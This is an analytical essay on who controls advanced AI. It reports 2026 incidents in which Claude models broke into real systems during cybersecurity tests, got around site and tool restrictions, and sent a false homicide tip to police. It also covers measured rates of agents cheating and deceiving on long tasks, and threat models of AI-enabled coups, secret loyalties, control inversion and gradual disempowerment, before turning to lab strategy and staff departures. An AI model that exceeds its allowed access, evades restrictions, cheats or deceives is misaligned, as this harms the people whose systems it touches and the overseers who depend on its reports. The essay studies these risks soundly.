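Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company's search had missed. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

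These cases are partly failures of the second condition, that the holder knows which orders to give. Anthropic meant Claude to attack imaginary targets, but the people who set up the test gave it real ones, so more obedient models would not necessarily have prevented the damage. The mistake does not excuse everything the models did, because a cautious human tester might have noticed that the targets were real and stopped.

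In October the company described a wider range of less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around limits on the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

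Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier intrusions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

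Two of the form submissions had different causes. In one test, the instructions clearly told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step, but it submitted the form several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. In the other, the same model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. Whoever wrote those instructions had not foreseen what the model would do, and Carlier and Davidson found that economic models leave out this kind of failure of foresight.

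Claude sent the tip on 18 July, but the police system marked it as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents. A developer cannot notify anyone of an incident, or correct its orders in response, until it knows the incident has happened.

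### How often AI systems do as asked

Famous incidents are poor evidence of how often AI systems misbehave. After finding the fourth intrusion, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known intrusions, or about one per 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as serious.

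That figure makes the models look safer than it should. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had no opportunity to break into anyone's system. Among the 9.2 million with signs of access, the rate is about one in 2.3 million. The search relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. The four incidents also exclude the lesser ones that Anthropic reported in October and one that a British government institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

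*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its Mythos Preview model, gives rates for milder misconduct. Anthropic's monitoring detected the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, and clear dishonesty or unauthorized data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%.

Developers get the conduct they intend less often on long and difficult tasks. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, AI agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that would take eight hours or more. Of the 44 misconduct incidents METR analysed, about 25 involved deception, and five of those could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

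The two sets of figures are less far apart than they look, because a long task takes many responses. If an agent evades a restriction in 0.01% of responses and needs 1,000 responses for a job, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10%. This assumes that each response carries the same independent risk. In practice the risk probably concentrates in tasks that an agent cannot finish honestly, as it did in July. The models also differ, and METR counted cheating only among runs that appeared to succeed.

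None of these figures directly measures how often AI systems do what people want, since a report can be honest and still answer the wrong question. But they suggest that delegation works most of the time, with an upper bound of 84% for the successful long runs that METR examined. Human organisations also fall short, as the false waiting-time records in England showed.

Models have also become easier to direct in some respects. In one coding test, where testers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike a minister overseeing hospital managers, developers can put the same system through the same situation thousands of times, change its training and test it again. Those methods work best for failures that testers think of and can recognise.

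### Obedient AI and lasting power

If developers solve these problems, AI could remove some of the limits on human power that earlier sections described. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue that AI capable of any mental work a person can do could preserve a detailed description of someone's aims without error and run institutions that pursued those aims for millions of years, or possibly trillions. Human rulers die and their successors want other things, whereas digital systems could keep many copies of the original aims, compare them and repair any that had changed.

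In effect, AI would satisfy the third condition, that holders keep both position and aims, far better than any constitution or founders' share has done. The argument depends on systems that faithfully pursue the aims they receive, and on enough economic and military power behind the institution to protect it from outsiders. It also requires extraordinary reliability. An institution with a 1% chance each year of losing its original aims has only a 37% chance of keeping them for a century. For even odds of keeping them for a million years, the yearly chance of losing them would have to be below about 0.00007%.

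A seizure of power would need obedience for a much shorter time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that taking over a country has so far required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems could replace them. A head of state could build an army or bureaucracy loyal to one person, and a company's leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves. If OpenAI's staff in 2023 had been mostly obedient AI systems, both the directors and a chief executive who wanted to ignore them would have had much less to fear from the staff.

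*AI-Enabled Coups* also describes secret loyalties, in which someone trains a system to serve them while everyone else believes it serves the organisation. Such a system would obey that person completely and betray its official holder. Making AI more obedient therefore does not always give more control to the people with formal authority over it.

### Control that slips away from everyone

In *Control Inversion*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would absorb power instead of granting it to its developers. To control a system, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, set limits, overrule its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre thinks they could not do these things to a system that had reason to resist and could think faster and plan better than they could. He also expects competition to push companies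 to hand over more decisions to AI before they have safeguards.

Aguirre thinks people would lose control even if the system meant well, because of the difference in speed and complexity between them. Suppose a company's AI staff worked fifty times as fast as its human director. They would do a year's work, or 250 working days, in a five-day week. A director who met them every Monday would approve a year's worth of decisions at a time and depend on the staff to say which ones mattered. Aghion and Tirole's principal also approves proposals without fully understanding them, but can choose to investigate, which this director would not have time to do.

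*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. The argument does not rely on superintelligence or a sudden takeover. Citizens could still vote and ministers could still sign orders while AI systems did the work, wrote the advice and shaped public debate. The imaginary health minister might keep the office and approve every plan for shorter waits, but have little effect on those plans.

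Companies and governments might gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, because those that kept people in charge of every decision would fall behind. One objection is that people who foresaw the danger could use obedient AI systems to protect their interests, for example by having them explain complicated policies or plan new institutions. That might work if people acted together early enough, but a company or country that acted alone would still face competition from the rest.

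### Whose intent the systems follow

The forecasts differ mainly over whether AI systems will reliably follow their holder's intent.

| Forecast | What it assumes about AI systems | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | They pursue fixed aims faithfully for a very long time | Whoever set the aims |
| AI-enabled coup | They obey a small group, openly or in secret | That group |
| Control inversion | Even if they mean well, people cannot keep up with them | The AI systems |
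| Gradual disempowerment | They may obey, but institutions no longer need people | Institutions run largely by AI |

If AI systems do follow their holder's intent, who holds them matters most, as people who favour Karnofsky's competition frame expect. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this division as well. Each company's AI could do exactly what the company asked, while competition determined what the company had to ask for. The fourth condition would then fail, as it did when Anthropic held back its first chatbot and OpenAI started the race anyway.

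The evidence from 2026 does not settle which forecast is right. Agents that break rules to get a better score are a poor choice for someone who wants exact results, but they could be good enough for someone who wants to seize a government in a week and does not mind some disorder. The same failure rate would ruin a plan meant to last a million years. Good conduct by current models does not refute Aguirre's argument either, because that argument concerns much more capable models that developers could not check as easily.

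## Arguments for and against gaining influence over transformative AI

People who worry about AI have to decide whether to start a company, take a job at one or campaign for the state to take charge, and they cannot wait to see which of these forecasts is right. The usual case for seeking influence has four premises, although people who make it seldom state them all:

1. Someone will build transformative AI whether or not we take part.
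2. Whoever holds power over its development shapes the result.
3. We would use that power better than the replacement holder.
4. Gaining the power does not do more harm than the power does good.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. Even if the first three are true, for example, a careful company could make matters worse by speeding up its rivals on its way to the lead.

### A careful company, a job inside one, or the state

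Anthropic's founders gave the best-known version of the argument, and Amodei restated it in the September essay that called for a slower pace. In this view, refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The strategy gives the company influence over its own models and over rivals that copy its practices, but probably little over either if it falls far behind.

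Employees make a similar case for working at such a company. A safety researcher there can study unreleased models and argue with the people who decide what to release, and someone less worried might take the job if that researcher turned it down. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Joe Benton, 2026) describes how this reasoning can trap people. Many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

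Others would rather put the state in charge. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed a few months earlier, predicted that the US government would take over the development of superintelligence and argued that it should. He thought that private companies could not protect the models from foreign spies, and that decisions about something so dangerous should be made through a government's chain of command.

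### Whether someone else would build it

In January 2026 Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. History partly supports this. The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and ChatGPT started a race while Anthropic was holding back its first chatbot. Political leaders have also shown little interest in stopping. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

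Even if someone is bound to build transformative AI, the timing matters. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since models then were too weak to show the problems. If a company's absence would delay the technology by a year at the right moment, the company could do more good by staying out, even if the first premise is true.

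The premise is also weaker for a leader than for a company far behind. Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, under which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for research on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader and move the frontier again. Even then, the former leader would not be the one advancing it, so whether a leader pushes the frontier forward is partly its own choice. Howard does not want progress to slow, and made the proposal to show what a company that did want this could do.

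People who accept the first premise can help make it true. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere "almost of resignation" in which colleagues took the race as given and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. If everyone in an industry reasons this way, the race continues even when most would prefer to stop. Benton thinks companies could build the technical means to limit the pace but lack political will and protection from competition law. Both could change, so the premise reflects the politics of 2026 more than a fixed fact about the technology.

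### Whether the careful company is better than its rivals

The founders of several AI companies thought they would handle the technology better than whoever was ahead. OpenAI's founders had Google in mind, and Anthropic's had OpenAI. Each new company added another competitor to the race its founders feared. In an open letter to AI researchers, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) notes that every American company claims to be the only one that would deploy AI morally, a claim that can be true of at most one of them.

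Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains how such a belief can outlast the evidence for it. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to late summer 2026 and led an internal research infrastructure team there. Anthropic's main justification for advancing the frontier is that it does not trust others to lead. The more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder their own work becomes to justify, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Zarkesh thinks this happens to individuals too, especially to people whose identity depends on doing good.

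According to Zarkesh, the belief that Anthropic had to stay ahead also changed its strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race in three ways:

- by advancing the frontier itself;
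- by giving Chinese developers better models to distil;
- by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI.

Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation. Companies can agree on a slower pace only if they trust one another to some extent, because even outside evaluators will have to make judgement calls. Companies usually guard figures on their initial training closely, so Zarkesh considers OpenAI's decision to publish some a conciliatory gesture. Zarkesh admits, however, that such figures are a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, and that OpenAI may prefer a measure that favours its own position. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find a reasonable objection to every possible agreement, and that even Anthropic will not be able to tell whether its real objection is to losing its lead.

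Zarkesh saw how Anthropic made decisions, so the account of its changing strategy is fairly strong evidence. The claim that Anthropic accelerated the whole race is harder to support, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it. ChatGPT came out first, and Google had the money and researchers to compete regardless. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next model, and thinks the company is now in an extraordinary position to do good.

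Claims that Anthropic has been a good influence on its rivals have the same weakness. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, as one would expect in a race to the top. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators, which could have produced similar frameworks anyway.

### The cost of joining the race

The fourth premise compares the good that a careful leader does with the harm of becoming one. In this invented example, a careful leader whose control works fully raises the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points, compared with the replacement holder. Joining the race lowers the chance by 4 points, because rivals hurry and agreements become harder to reach. The net effect is

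6 − 4 = +2 points.

If half of the leader's effect is lost, for example because AI systems do not behave as intended or competitors do what the leader refuses to do, the net effect is

3 − 4 = −1 point.

Losing control reduces the benefit but leaves the harm unchanged. If a fraction *k* of the leader's effect survives, the net effect is 6*k* − 4, so joining is worthwhile only if *k* is above two-thirds. For the imaginary minister, each of the four conditions held nine times in ten, and all four held together about 66% of the time. A leader with the same odds, who had full effect when all four held and none otherwise, would on average do slightly more harm than good.

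Other changes to the figures matter as much as the quality of control:

| Situation | Gain | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control works fully | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Half the effect is lost | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Control works fully, but the company has only an even chance of taking the lead | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Control works fully, but the replacement holder is better than feared, which halves the gain | 3 | 4 | −1 |
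| Half the effect is lost, but the replacement holder is worse than feared, which doubles the full gain to 12 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Half the effect is lost, but three-quarters of the harm would have happened anyway | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Joining the race therefore does more good than harm if the likely alternative is much worse, if the company can probably take the lead and keep control of how it uses that lead, or if the race would be nearly as fast without the company. A company can also reduce the harm directly, for instance by keeping its most capable models private so that rivals cannot learn from them, or by accepting limits that reduce its lead.

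Amodei and Zarkesh could both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about founding Anthropic, because Zarkesh would estimate a smaller gain and a larger harm. Nobody has measured either number, and the two depend on each other. A founder who thinks very badly of rivals will expect a large gain from beating them, and will then race harder and trust them less, which increases the harm. If the founder is wrong about the rivals, that gain does not exist.

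A company already at the front faces a different calculation, because quitting would not undo the harm it has done. If continuing does only 1 more point of harm and half of its effect survives, staying is worth 3 − 1 = +2, even if founding the company was a mistake. This may be why Zarkesh can doubt that Anthropic has made the world better off and still want it to use its position well. But repeating this reasoning is risky, because each new decision leaves out the harm already done. A company can therefore take a series of steps that each look worthwhile but together do more harm than good.

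### Leaving and staying

Bengio asks researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He thinks the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He told CBS News in November that even safety staff "in some ways" contribute to the danger (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He admits to years of motivated reasoning about his own research and says he does not judge those who stay. He also concedes the main argument for staying, that insiders have vastly more information and resources than the public.

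Bengio has an interest in the answer because he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero is another attempt to influence AI by building it. It has no shareholders, but it depends on government funding and on larger companies adopting its methods.

Benton left Anthropic to evaluate companies from outside, at METR. He doubts that the public will demand limits on AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is improving. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton wants companies to report more about their progress and their accidents, and to let independent organisations check whether they meet minimum safety standards. Working from outside means giving up any say over what a particular company does next. It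 also leaves the evaluator dependent on what companies let it see and publish, as METR found at Anthropic.

One objection to Bengio's advice is that the people who follow it will be the ones a company most needs. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to a reckless release, and 200 of them resign without being replaced, the objectors fall from 30% of the staff to 12.5%. Something like this happened at OpenAI. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, four employees known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, and all four were gone by May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had led a safety team that struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team. Leike had argued his case inside the company for quite some time before resigning,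 so his experience also shows that an insider may achieve little without the right to allocate resources.

The argument for staying also has a weakness, because it often assumes that an employee is so easy to replace that leaving would change nothing, yet important enough to change the company from within. Researchers who are hard to replace have influence, but their departure would also slow the work. Both assumptions can hold for someone with ordinary technical skills and an unusual willingness to object. Even if a company can replace one employee, it may be unable to replace hundreds, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

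### What staff have changed

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes how a small number of researchers came to influence decisions that formally belonged to their employers. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Employees have no right to decide company policy, but they supply something essential that is hard to get elsewhere, which is how Pfeffer and Salancik explained influence over organisations.

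OpenAI's staff used this influence against a political group called Leading the Future, which opposes rules that it thinks would unduly delay AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given the group $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's links to the group. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. The statement pleased some employees, but it did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group.

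At the end of September, The New York Times reported that the Brockmans had dropped plans to give another $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits staff pressure, citing internal messages. This was a considerable success, since employees have no authority over how their president spends his own money. But the group already had the first $25 million, and three weeks later Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that it was spending millions to influence at least 48 races for Congress.

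Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill requiring independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the pace of its own technological progress ultimately drives its policy. Executives were also responding to public anger and safety incidents, and some now expect regulation and want to shape it. Any of these could explain the change without pressure from employees, so the decision about Brockman's money is better evidence of employees' influence than the bills are.

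Coxon influenced the debate by resigning from Anthropic, after three years of working on the initial training of models there and at OpenAI. He announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving because neither company was acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so it is hard to accuse him of resigning for money.

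The post received more than 170 million views, and several of his colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Amodei's call for a slower pace came four days after the resignation and added to the public attention, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so it is hard to say how much of that attention Coxon produced alone.

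Other people had resigned over similar fears without this effect, including William Saunders from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* attributed part of the difference to a summer of news about out-of-control AI agents. It also predicted that no one would force the companies to change within the next few months, because Congress had started a long recess and the United States and China were not close to an agreement. Someone who gives up a position to protest publicly therefore cannot know in advance whether the protest will have an enormous effect or almost none.

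Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, thinks the results of pressure on AI companies are "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He says this is because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff will decide they work for the bad guys and leave. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes quit, and wants journalists and outside experts to keep up the pressure too. This fear can influence executives only while some people who might leave are still there, which is a reason not to follow Bengio's advice all at once. Wiblin's judgement may be too favourable, because the press reports successes, such as a president cancelling a donation, but usually not failures, such as a manager ignoring a complaint.

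### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misconduct. Over the summer Balesni and others had written a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development.

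On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

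OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

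The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say they received no written explanation. Their accounts of what they were told differ:

- Korbak says the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it.
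- Wang says the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not a problem.

Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Wiblin thinks the differing explanations were probably pretexts. That is a fair suspicion, but the company may have had a real reason that it would not disclose, or it may have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who annoyed it. The public record does not show which of these happened.

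The effect on other staff does not depend on OpenAI's motive. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they could be fired next without being told why (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). If they do, OpenAI's leaders will hear less bad news, as Wintrobe's dictators did, and will know less about which orders to give.

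The researchers had more success with their ideas than with their careers. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models' reasoning visible required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The company also let METR and Redwood Research test its safety systems from inside, although it redacted some of what METR could report. Someone who wants a particular result may sometimes get part of it but lose the position that made it possible.

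The earlier METR investigation also shows how much insiders and outsiders can depend on each other. METR needed OpenAI's records and Korbak's help to explain the Hugging Face attack. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report was a turning point for him, and Amodei cited the attack in his call for a slower pace. Nobody at METR had authority at OpenAI or Anthropic, yet its report probably influenced both companies more than most of their own employees did. If every safety-minded employee had already left, METR might have had nobody inside to work with.

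### Giving control to the state

A government would not have to join a race between its own companies, because it could set rules for all of them. This would remove part of the harm in the fourth premise, though the race with other countries would remain. The third premise is harder for supporters of state control to defend, because they cannot choose who will hold the power after the next election. If one president would raise the chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points and the next would lower it by 10, and each is equally likely to be in office when it matters, state control lowers the chance by 2 points on average.

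Trump's opposition to slowing down AI development and his administration's treatment of Anthropic are reasons to doubt at least one holder of power. Wiblin argues that the most dangerous arrangement is to give control over AI companies to the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence services. He would rather leave the regulation of catastrophic risks to states such as California for some time.

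A government can also have the power to stop a dangerous project without running it. Under the draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress, only the commerce secretary could have asked a court to order a project stopped, and each order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin objects that the draft leaves too much to one official and suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the court as well, though he understands why Anthropic did not want to give more discretion to an administration that had been hostile to it.

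Allowing more officials to apply to the court would make it more likely that someone acts on a real danger. If ten officials would each act with a probability of 0.3, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Needless applications would increase too. If each official had a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model, at least one would do so about 40% of the time, and the court would have to recognise the mistake. The arrangement could be much safer than relying on one official if the judge is good at this. But a judge who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one would have to rely on experts, and in 2026 most of the people who know these models best work for the companies that build them.
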